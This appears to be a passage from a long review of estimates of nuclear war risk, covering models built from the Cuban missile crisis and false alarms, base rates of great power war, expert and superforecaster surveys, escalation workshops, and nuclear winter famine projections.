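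History could not tell him how often such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, so he turned to people who had lived through one. Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about one in 100. Hellman used 10% to 50%. He discounted Bundy because nobody in Washington had known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines or allowed properly for the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. He used the same range for the chance that a first nuclear strike would grow into a full-scale war. The result was

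0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

He calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba, but it is one only if the inputs are right. If Bundy's figure were used as the lower limit, the bottom of the range would fall to 0.002%. Baum and colleagues say he should also have used ranges for the first two steps, because with slightly different luck there might have been one starting event, or five.

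Hellman later changed his method. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) estimates the annual risk of a major nuclear war only to the nearest power of ten. A risk of 10% a year is too high, because the world would have had one chance in 400 of getting through the past 60 years without such a war. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it implies that the world could expect to last about 1,000 years under present policies, with ten to twenty crises like that of 1962 in that time. That leaves 1%, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%.

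The case against an annual risk as low as 0.1% is weaker than the case against one as high as 10%. If a crisis like Cuba happens once every 66 years and carries the 10% risk of full-scale war that Hellman treats as a minimum, the risk is 0.15% a year. To reach 1% from such crises alone, each would need about a two-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, which is higher than Kennedy's highest estimate. Lesser crises and other routes to war could make up the difference, but Hellman does not quantify them. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counts two major crises, in 1962 and 1983, and arrives at an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years, or about 0.3% a year.

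### False alarms between the United States and Russia

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled in more detail how war could start because Washington or Moscow believes a false alarm. Their model follows an alarm up through the levels of American warning conference that Hart and Goldwater counted. An alarm reaches the second level if another type of sensor seems to confirm it, and it reaches the president if officers are then confident in the warning. War starts only if he then decides to fire. To calculate the rate of inadvertent war, they multiply the rate of each kind of alarm by its chance of getting through each stage, then add the results.

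The alarm counts come from American records for 1977 to 1983, when NORAD held between 43 and 255 of its lowest-level conferences to assess alarms each year, and either none or two at the next level. For the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis, the model starts from Hellman's estimate of 2% and allows a range of 0 to 6%. It assumes a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days, based on shorter and longer datings of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The model also includes the possibility that one side mistakes a terrorist nuclear explosion for an attack by the other, but this adds very little to the risk.

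Other steps have almost no record. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a president to consider firing. This was the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Yeltsin did not fire. For steps that have never failed, they used the reasoning behind Laplace's rule, but with a range of possible values instead of one number. Laplace's rule gives a one-in-three chance of failure after a single success. A computer then drew 10,000 sets of inputs from all these ranges and calculated the risk for each.

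The model assumes that in calm periods, both satellites and radar must report an attack before a leader would consider firing. In a crisis, it assumes that one type of sensor is enough, and that an alarm officers can't clear up in time may also count. Some evidence supports this distinction. The nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two of these justified high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to war, one faulty sensor could be enough to justify high confidence.

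The results averaged 2% a year, with a median of 0.9%, and 90% of them fell between 0.02% and 7%. In a second version, which assumes that leaders never believe an alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. So about half of the average risk in the main version comes from crises. On the model's average inputs, crises take up only about 0.16% of the time, or roughly half a day a year, so a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as a calm day.

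These figures are probably too high. Together they imply that about one crisis in three would end in a mistaken launch, before counting any deliberate use. This high rate comes largely from how the model treats steps with little history. Barrett and colleagues admit that some of their inputs are probably overestimates, though they also warn that the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong. It treats Russian warning systems as equivalent to American ones, and its alarm data were already 30 years old in 2013. Cutting false alarms also lowers the estimated risk less than one would expect, because the record then contains fewer alarms that officers handled correctly.

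Barrett and colleagues point out that their median is close to Hellman's 1%. The similarity is weak confirmation, because they took their crisis rate from Hellman, and his figure covers every cause of war while theirs covers only false alarms.

Baum and colleagues later tried to cover all routes to nuclear war, with 14 scenarios and a list of 60 historical incidents. Their basic equation has two parts:

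rate of nuclear war = (threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs of attack × chance that a false belief leads to a launch).

The threats may come from a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting. Baum and colleagues did not put numbers into the equation, because historians disagree so much about how close the 60 incidents came to war. They argue that tension raises all four terms, since it makes threats and some kinds of false alarm more common and makes leaders more likely to act on either. If tension doubled each term, the risk would be four times as high.

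### What tense years could contribute

A simple example shows how far an average can hide this. Suppose that one year in five is tense and carries a 1% chance of nuclear war, while every other year carries 0.1%. The average is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28% a year.

Tense years account for 0.2 of that 0.28 percentage points, or about 71% of the risk. On these assumptions, the chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear war is about 80%. It would also be about 80% if tension made no difference and every year carried the same 0.28% risk. We therefore cannot tell from the absence of nuclear war over that period whether tension multiplies the risk by ten or has no effect.

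Whether tension itself raises the risk of nuclear war matters a great deal for policy. In this example, 25 years of unbroken tension would bring a 22% chance of nuclear war, and 25 years of unbroken calm about 2.5%. If tension had no effect, the chance would be about 7% either way.

The numbers in the example are invented, but some estimates imply differences much larger than its factor of ten. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk over 66 years, which would make it at least 80 times as dangerous as an average month. In October 2022 he compared the risk to Russian roulette, with the world pulling the trigger about once every 15 years before Russia invaded Ukraine and about once a year during the war. That is a rise from about 1% to about 17% a year. At 17%, the first three years of the war would have carried a 42% chance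 of a major nuclear war. No such war happened, which is mild evidence against the higher figure.

All these estimates of the effect of tension rest on judgement, and they do not separate that effect from the effect of the disputes behind it. A war in Ukraine or a blockade of Cuba creates its own dangers, such as ships and aircraft meeting at close range, and friendlier language between leaders would not remove them.

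### How often great powers go to war

A nuclear war between great powers would probably start from a crisis or a conventional war, and great power wars have a much longer record than nuclear weapons. Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict*, a profile published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts about two such wars a century over the past 500 years, or 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of 80 years without one was about 20%, so the peace since 1945 could be luck. Nuclear deterrence, trade or international institutions could also have made such wars rarer.

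Aaron Clauset tested the claim that the world entered a "long peace" after 1945 in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to x raised to the power −1.53. Under this distribution, most wars are fairly small, but a few are so large that the average size does not converge, however many wars are counted.

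Large wars, which Clauset defines as the deadliest quarter, became rarer after 1939. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the change, he repeatedly simulated the history, keeping each war's start date but drawing its size at random from the historical list. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long with as few large wars as the one after 1940. Under the same model, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

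This does not prove that nothing changed. Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years before a statistician could confidently distinguish it from luck. A test that needs so much data would miss a moderate improvement. Most of the 95 wars did not involve two great powers, so a fall in great power wars alone might barely show in the data. Clauset accepts that the world may have become more peaceful, but thinks the change cannot have been dramatic.

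Other researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports the view of Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb that gaps between big wars are so long that a few decades of peace are not statistically significant. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in raw war sizes either, but notes that the risk of dying in battle seems to have fallen since 1945. Clauset objects that dividing deaths by a fast-growing world population nearly always produces a decline. Deaths per head are the better measure of a person's risk of dying in battle, but the number of wars matters more for estimating the chance of another great power war.

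The timing of wars is also in dispute. Clauset finds that wars start at a constant average rate worldwide. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds that the gaps between conflicts follow a power law, including for individual pairs of states. Under such a law, the longer two states have been at peace, the less likely they are to fight in the next year. Both findings can be true, because many irregular sequences can look random when combined. If the second holds for the great powers, a constant 2% a year is too pessimistic for rivals who have long avoided war.

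Clare combined the two views. Before accounting for the peace since 1945, he gave a 65% probability to the view that the risk of great power war had stayed the same and 35% to the view that it had fallen. Accounting for those 77 years of peace reversed the weights, and the combined estimate is a 45% chance of a great power war in the following 77 years, a figure that 80,000 Hours repeats. Clare has also forecast a roughly 35% chance of a direct great power conflict by 2100. The 80,000 Hours profile is more pessimistic. It puts the chance at about one in three before 2050, citing worse relations between the powers and competition over AI. Nothing new in the historical record explains the difference, so here too the effect of tension is a judgement.

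### Objections to the numbers

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give a badly wrong answer if the steps are connected. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables both, such as an exhausted crew, both fail about once in 200 times. Tension is this kind of shared cause. The usual reply is that each probability should be conditional, meaning that it already takes the earlier steps into account. Hellman's probabilities are conditional, and Barrett and colleagues treat crises separately from calm. But Barrett and colleagues assume that alarms arrive at random within each period and that nothing the two governments do affects the chance of a crisis, so their model leaves out alarms that themselves start a crisis.

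Critics also say that the inputs are largely invented. Hellman answers that even a crude estimate is useful, because a risk of one in 100 million a year would be acceptable and a risk of one in 100 would not. Barrett and colleagues trust their comparisons between policies more than their estimates of total risk. In their model, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to check an alarm. Such comparisons are useful, but some only restate the model's assumptions. For example, keeping both countries' forces at lower alert half the time roughly halves the risk in the model, because it assumes that no false alarm leads to a launch during those periods. In *Reflections*, Scouras reviews case studies, expert judgement, risk assessment and complex systems theory, and concludes that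 none is enough without the others.

The historical record is also biased, because people can only look back on a past in which no nuclear war killed everyone, however dangerous that past was. Baum and colleagues conclude that the true risk is probably higher than estimates based on that record.

The size of this effect depends on how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone. If the risk of nuclear war is 3% a year, the chance of 81 years without one is 8.5%. If one nuclear war in 100 killed everyone, the chance that a living observer would find no nuclear war in those 81 years would rise only to 8.6%. If half of all nuclear wars did, it would be about 16%. The objection therefore matters for estimates of human extinction, but hardly at all for the chance of a single nuclear strike or a war between India and Pakistan, because billions of people would survive either.

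## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Hellman, and later Barrett and his colleagues, had to guess the probability of steps towards nuclear war that have never happened. Other researchers ask people to estimate the probability of nuclear war directly, and prefer people whose past forecasts were accurate. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The Good Judgment Project identified the first of them in tournaments that ran from 2011 to 2015, where they outperformed intelligence analysts on questions about world events.

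### Ten million deaths by 2045

In spring 2024, for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters to estimate the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. The specialists had at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on this and a second round of questions, and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their reasoning. A separate group of 401 members of the American public answered a shorter version.

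| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| US public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

The last column spreads each median evenly over 21 years. Hellman's estimate of 1% a year would come to 19% by 2045, which would put him among the most worried quarter of the experts. The experts differ more from one another than their median differs from the superforecasters' median.

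Some participants with low forecasts argued that only a large exchange against cities could reach the threshold of 10 million deaths, so they could expect a nuclear strike on a battlefield and still answer 1%. They also pointed to the years without nuclear war since 1945 and to the fear of retaliation. Participants with high forecasts cited the fighting that already involved nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control.

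Participants also estimated how much each of the main rivalries contributes to the risk of a future catastrophe. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, an online summary by Open Nuclear Network, which helped run the survey, gives the average shares as 26% for Russia and NATO, 20% for the Korean Peninsula, 19% for India and Pakistan, 14% for Israel and Iran, and 13% for China and the United States. Experts on Korea rated their own region as more dangerous than other experts did, and the difference was not statistically significant for any other rivalry. Very few participants came from Russia, China or either Korea, and most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks rather than in governments or armed forces.

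An article based on the survey followed. *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), Harvard Kennedy School's announcement of a talk by the researcher Alexander Sorg on the article, reports the same medians and the same favourite policy. But the forecasts date from 2024, before India's strikes on Pakistani bases and the end of New START.

### How far a clash would shift the estimate

The participants also estimated the chance of various events before 2030 and, for each event, gave a new forecast for 2045 assuming it had happened. In the table, "fighting" means more than 500 deaths in a calendar year, and the multipliers show how much the median participant would raise the original forecast.

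| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear strike | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent nuclear strike | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Russia–US fighting | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO state | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
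| China–US fighting | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| India–Pakistan fighting | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |

The median expert thinks fighting between Russia and the United States would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe from 5% to about 15%, a large increase that still leaves about an 85% chance of avoiding one. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast after an accidental explosion, because they think it would frighten governments into taking more care.

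The same figures show how much it would help to know that an event was not coming. If P is the original forecast, q the chance of the event and r the multiplier, the forecast without the event is

P(1 − qr) / (1 − q).

Ruling out Russian–American fighting before 2030 would lower the median expert's forecast only slightly, from 5% to about 4.4%, because this expert already thought such fighting unlikely. Ruling out an invasion of Taiwan would lower it to about 2.8%.

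That is hard to reconcile with the 13% of the blame that participants gave to the rivalry between China and the United States. Part of the mismatch may come from combining medians, since only 36 experts supplied the Taiwan multiplier. But an invasion would also suggest that relations between great powers had become much worse, which would be a reason to worry about Korea or Europe too. Williams and colleagues warn that the multipliers reflect what people would believe on learning of an event, which can differ from what the event would cause. The multiplier of three for a clash between Russia and NATO is therefore a poor measure of the effect of tension, because it combines the danger of the fighting with whatever hostility the fighting would reveal.

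Signs of tension short of war hardly moved the forecasts. The median participant would not change their estimate after a summit between adversaries, a North Korean nuclear test or a terrorist attack in India that Indians blamed on Pakistan. Many individuals would, but they disagreed about whether to raise or lower it. Forecasts to 2045 already allow for many ups and downs in tension, so one more summit adds little information. These forecasters evidently think most of the added danger comes from open fighting between nuclear powers, so the chance of such fighting is important.

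In the summer of 2025, Bormann's *Expert Survey of Conflict Risk* asked 210 scholars at German universities about the risk of conflict between Russia and the European Union. Their median forecast was a 30% chance of a deadly Russian attack on an EU state within five years, and a 15% chance of a war with at least 1,000 deaths. A minority of very high answers raised the averages to 36% and 26%. The 15% median for war is somewhat above the 10% that nuclear experts gave in 2024 for fighting between Russia and a NATO state other than the United States. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference is weak evidence that the danger grew.

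The median forecast of the scholars Bormann surveyed comes to 0.22% per pair of states, less than three times the historical frequency of such clashes. One deadly clash a year among about 1,200 pairs is 0.08% per pair, but Bormann puts it at 0.0008%, and this arithmetic error leads him to conclude that the forecasts exceed the historical frequency by several orders of magnitude. He also counts nearly half of the respondents as statistically illiterate because they thought an attack more likely if the war in Ukraine ended on the current front line, or better for Russia, than it was overall. But a conditional probability can be higher than the overall one, just as rain is more likely than usual when the sky is dark. Those respondents may have believed that success in Ukraine would encourage Moscow. Their answers are among the few direct forecasts of how one war's outcome would affect the chance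 of another.

### How much policies might cut the risk

Williams and colleagues asked participants to estimate only the causal effects of policies. For a treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, participants were to count the effect of its limits on weapons and ignore the better relations that signing it would indicate. The table gives the median estimates for six policies, including the chance that governments would decide on each within three years.

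| Policy | Experts: cut in risk | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption | Superforecasters: chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Fail-safe reviews in all nuclear states | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command, with a halt to high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
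| Ratification of the test ban by all nuclear states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty against producing more bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | | |

In a fail-safe review, a state checks its own nuclear systems for ways they could be used by mistake or without authorisation. Sceptics among the participants argued that mistakes account for little of the danger, that nuclear states already review their systems, and that some would do it badly. The median expert thought an inadvertent strike slightly more likely than a deliberate one, while the median superforecaster thought it only a fifth as likely, which helps to explain why experts expected more from the reviews.

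Several participants doubted that a rival would answer a hotline call in a crisis, since some states have ignored existing hotlines. Participants disagreed most about the proposal to end the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. About a tenth thought it would increase the risk, by slowing an American response or making the threat of one less believable.

Even a large proportional cut in a small risk is small in absolute terms. The communications network would lower the median expert's forecast by about 0.85 percentage points, but the median superforecaster's by only 0.1 points. A policy that would cut the risk by a quarter is also worth much less if it has only a 15% chance of being adopted. The experts thought a $500 million campaign would raise the chance of adoption to 25% for the network and 30% for fail-safe reviews, while the superforecasters put the figures at 18% and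 10%.

Smaller groups of experts considered policies for particular rivalries. Ten of them forecast that a regular high-level nuclear dialogue between the United States and China would cut the risk by 25%, and gave it a 45% chance of happening. Twenty-five expected a successor to New START to cut the risk by 20%. These groups are small, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards arms restraint, although some experts think stronger arsenals would make war less likely. Still, the participants valued regular contact far more than a single meeting. If they are right, the dialogue that the three leaders promised at Shenzhen matters more than the summit itself, provided it takes place.

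### Why the two groups differ

Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and debated them from June to October 2022. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the median superforecaster saw a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert saw an 8% chance. For human extinction caused by nuclear weapons, the figures were 0.074% and 0.55%. The two groups disagreed partly about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, and partly about how much weight to give the long record without nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion,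 although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

Different starting points probably explain part of the gap. Superforecasters tend to start with how often something has happened, which for nuclear war between nuclear powers is never, and adjust from there. Specialists know the close calls in detail, and people who think nuclear war is likely have more reason to make a career of preventing it. Incentives also differ, as speakers pointed out at a July 2025 panel summarized in Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025). Superforecasters are usually rewarded for accuracy, while experts who raise the alarm too often seldom have their forecasts scored.

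To judge their participants without waiting until 2045, Williams and colleagues asked each of them to predict the median expert's answer. Some earlier research suggests that people who do this well also forecast events well. The third of experts who did it worst put the risk of catastrophe at a median of 25%, against 2% for the best third and 0.5% for the middle third. This may not be a reason to discount the most alarming forecasts, because people who believe that 25% is right will naturally expect colleagues to agree, which alone would give them a bad score. When experts predicted their colleagues' forecasts of events before 2030, the better predictors generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe.

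The best argument for the superforecasters is their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Most of the evidence for lasting skill, however, comes from questions with answers one to six months away. Tournaments also do little to test skill on unlikely events. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of each event is 1%. A forecaster who always says 5% will score worse than one who says 1% by an average of only

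(0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016

per question, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. A forecaster could therefore win tournaments while being wrong by a factor of five about rare events, and a factor of five is the whole gap between the two medians for 2045.

If the catastrophe does not happen by 2045, that will not settle which group's forecast was better. The median expert gives a 95% chance of avoiding it and the median superforecaster 99%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1. A 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar has the same problem. The median estimate among his 79 specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that estimate implied an 80% chance that none would.

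The few longer tests do not show that generalists are better on this subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to borders. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Past frequencies are a less reliable guide when the world changes quickly. On AI, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to results that then occurred, and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

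Secrecy makes nuclear forecasts even harder to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* includes a question on whether the United States or China will have put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028. The answer will depend on what is publicly known in 2038. The superforecasters' record is a good reason to take their 1% estimate seriously, but it isn't strong enough to make the experts' 5% unreasonable.

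### Forecasts during the war in Ukraine

Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a team of the forecasting site's best contributors put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%. They thought this was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. In March, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a Londoner's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

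By October Russian forces were close to collapse in parts of Ukraine, and Putin was talking about nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) summarises an article by Polina Sinovets, who thinks the world came very close to a second Cuban missile crisis. The best-known estimate of the time, from American intelligence, was a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian troops encircled his forces in Kherson. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), by Jamie Kwong and two colleagues, cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported the figure.

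Putin gave no such order. In November the Russian army withdrew from the city across the Dnipro river before anyone could encircle it, so the forecast's condition was never met and nobody can say whether 50% was too high. The forecast may also have helped to prevent such an order. After a briefing on it, Joe Biden reportedly spoke of nuclear "Armageddon", and his officials began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using nuclear weapons. His secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later said that even a rise in the chance of nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent" was extremely serious, and that this fear had contributed to American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

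In 2024, Kwong and her colleagues ran workshops on North Korea, Russia and China with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and others to see how far experts would agree about a crisis of this kind. Each hypothetical crisis began in 2029 with 25 deaths and could escalate through five steps: 100 more deaths, the adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert, the adversary using nuclear weapons in the region, the United States using nuclear weapons, and a nuclear strike on an American state. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each step to the next, and could add routes that skipped steps.

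Participants' forecasts of a strike on an American state in one of the China scenarios differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Small disagreements about each of the five steps multiply, so a 10% chance at every step gives one in 100,000 overall, while a 1% chance gives one in 10 billion. Participants tended to be confident about which route a crisis would take to all-out war, but together they named at least five routes for every scenario. Because the forecasts varied so much, Kwong and her colleagues could not tell whether a crisis with China was more dangerous than one with Russia or North Korea. A participant's field made no difference to the estimates, unlike in the larger surveys.

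The participants agreed more about some parts of the process. In about two-thirds of cases, their figures implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop after the adversary's first use than to continue to American use, and least likely to reach an American state. That optimism fits the survey, in which the median expert thought that even open war between Russia and the United States would probably not kill 10 million people with nuclear weapons. The participants also thought nuclear alerts could come early. If an adversary did alert its forces, they estimated a 40% to 45% chance that it would do so before 100 more people had died. Such alerts are one way tension could become dangerous before much fighting, and the Carnegie researchers think efforts to prevent them deserve more attention.

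Kwong and her colleagues advise leaders to demand a range with every forecast. A president who hears only "50%" cannot tell whether every analyst said 50% or whether their answers ran from 5% to 95%. They also advise leaders to ask advisers, separately if possible, how they think a war would escalate. Two advisers may both say 10% for different reasons, and a policy that blocks one route to escalation may do nothing about the other. Kwong and her colleagues admit that few leaders are comfortable with probabilities and that staff may hide the uncertainty to make a decision simpler.

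## How many people a nuclear war could kill

Williams and colleagues defined a nuclear catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people, and even the smallest war that climate scientists usually model would kill more than that. In the abstract of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon says explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. He says failed harvests and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, or nearly everyone. He considers deaths from the explosions fairly easy to calculate, but deaths from environmental change hard to predict.

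### From the explosion to the harvest

The heat of a nuclear explosion burns people and starts fires kilometres away, and the blast wave knocks down buildings. A weapon that explodes near the ground also lifts debris that falls back as radioactive fallout, much of it nearby and within a day. Scientists know these effects well because doctors recorded the injuries in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and weapons tests provided measurements of blast. In 1954, fallout from an American test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for philanthropists, cites a warning by Scouras that knowledge of nuclear weapons is skewed towards effects that are easy to observe and measure.

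Much less is known about the fires. The blast can put flames out, or it can leave smouldering rubble that later feeds a larger fire. If there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found poor data on how much burnable material modern cities contain, how rubble burns and how much soot the fires produce. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed.

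The height the soot reaches matters as much as the amount. In the lower atmosphere, rain and contact with the ground remove it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years, and sunlight heats it so that it rises further. It blocks sunlight, causing a nuclear winter in which land cools quickly, rainfall drops and crops fail.

Recent forest fires have shown part of the process that could cause famine after a nuclear war. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where the sun's heat lifted it higher and winds carried it around the world for months. But the largest of these smoke plumes contained about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the main famine projections.

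### Projected famine

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues, including Toon, published the most widely cited of those projections. They put six quantities of soot into a climate model, then used the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight in models of crops and sea fishing. The smallest scenario cooled the world's croplands by up to 1.5°C and the largest by up to 14.8°C, and the effects lasted about a decade. Calories from crops fell by 7% over the first five years in the smallest scenario, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years of the largest.

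| War | Weapons on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
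| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The last column depends on assumptions about people as well as climate. Xia and colleagues assumed that everyone had eaten the stored food in the first year, that countries had stopped trading food, and that each country gave people half of the grain it had fed to animals. Each country then fed as many people as it could at 1,911 kilocalories a day. The column counts the people whom countries could not feed at that level, out of the 6.7 billion who lived in the countries studied in 2010.

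Deaths from hunger would depend heavily on trade and on how governments and households used food. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the same harvests could lead to 2.5 billion deaths from hunger or almost none. In the model, there was enough food for everyone if the world shared it equally, gave people all the grain fed to animals and wasted nothing at home. Even with normal harvests and no war, a halt in trade would leave about 5% of people, or 350 million, unfed. The 255 million in the smallest scenario may be due more to the halt in trade than to the soot.

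Other omissions could make the estimate by Xia and colleagues too high or too low. They left out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light, which could save many lives. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the extra ultraviolet light that would follow damage to the ozone layer. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a paper by the security scholar Nick Ritchie, adds that even a "limited" exchange could bring down water and power systems and raise food prices far from any explosion. Countries that could not run their ports would struggle to share food, even if they wanted to.

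The war scenarios are also large for today's arsenals. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, so they could not explode 500. The scenario for the United States and Russia puts 4,400 warheads on cities, more than the two countries have deployed. The National Academies committee proposed 2,000 for a large war, on a mixture of urban and other targets, and thought a country would more plausibly use about half its arsenal than all of it. However, using fewer warheads would not reduce the famine proportionally. Doubling the weapons from 250 to 500 adds only about a quarter to the soot, presumably because the first weapons hit the densest cities.

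### How much soot would rise

Scientists have argued over nuclear winter since the early 1980s, when Toon, the astronomer Carl Sagan and others first described it. Sagan concluded that even a successful first strike might be suicidal, because smoke from the enemy's cities could ruin the attacker's harvests. The physicist Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, called Sagan a "propagandizer". According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but argued that nobody knew enough to be sure.

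The dispute is now narrower, with researchers disagreeing mainly about the fires and much less about what soot does once it is high in the atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons-design laboratory, simulated a war of 100 small weapons between India and Pakistan. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, compared with 5 million in Xia's smallest scenario. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it, so the climate cooled only slightly. When the team instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they found cooling similar to that in earlier studies.

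Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen, who all later became Xia's co-authors, replied that the simulated fire had too little to burn to represent a dense South Asian city, and that the simulation ended too soon. Reisner's group stood by its result. Researchers at Livermore then found that both outcomes were possible. With little fuel on each square metre, the soot stayed low and washed out, but with a great deal it rose high enough to cool the climate for years. The effect on the climate therefore depends on how much fuel the cities contain, and the National Academies committee found that information missing.

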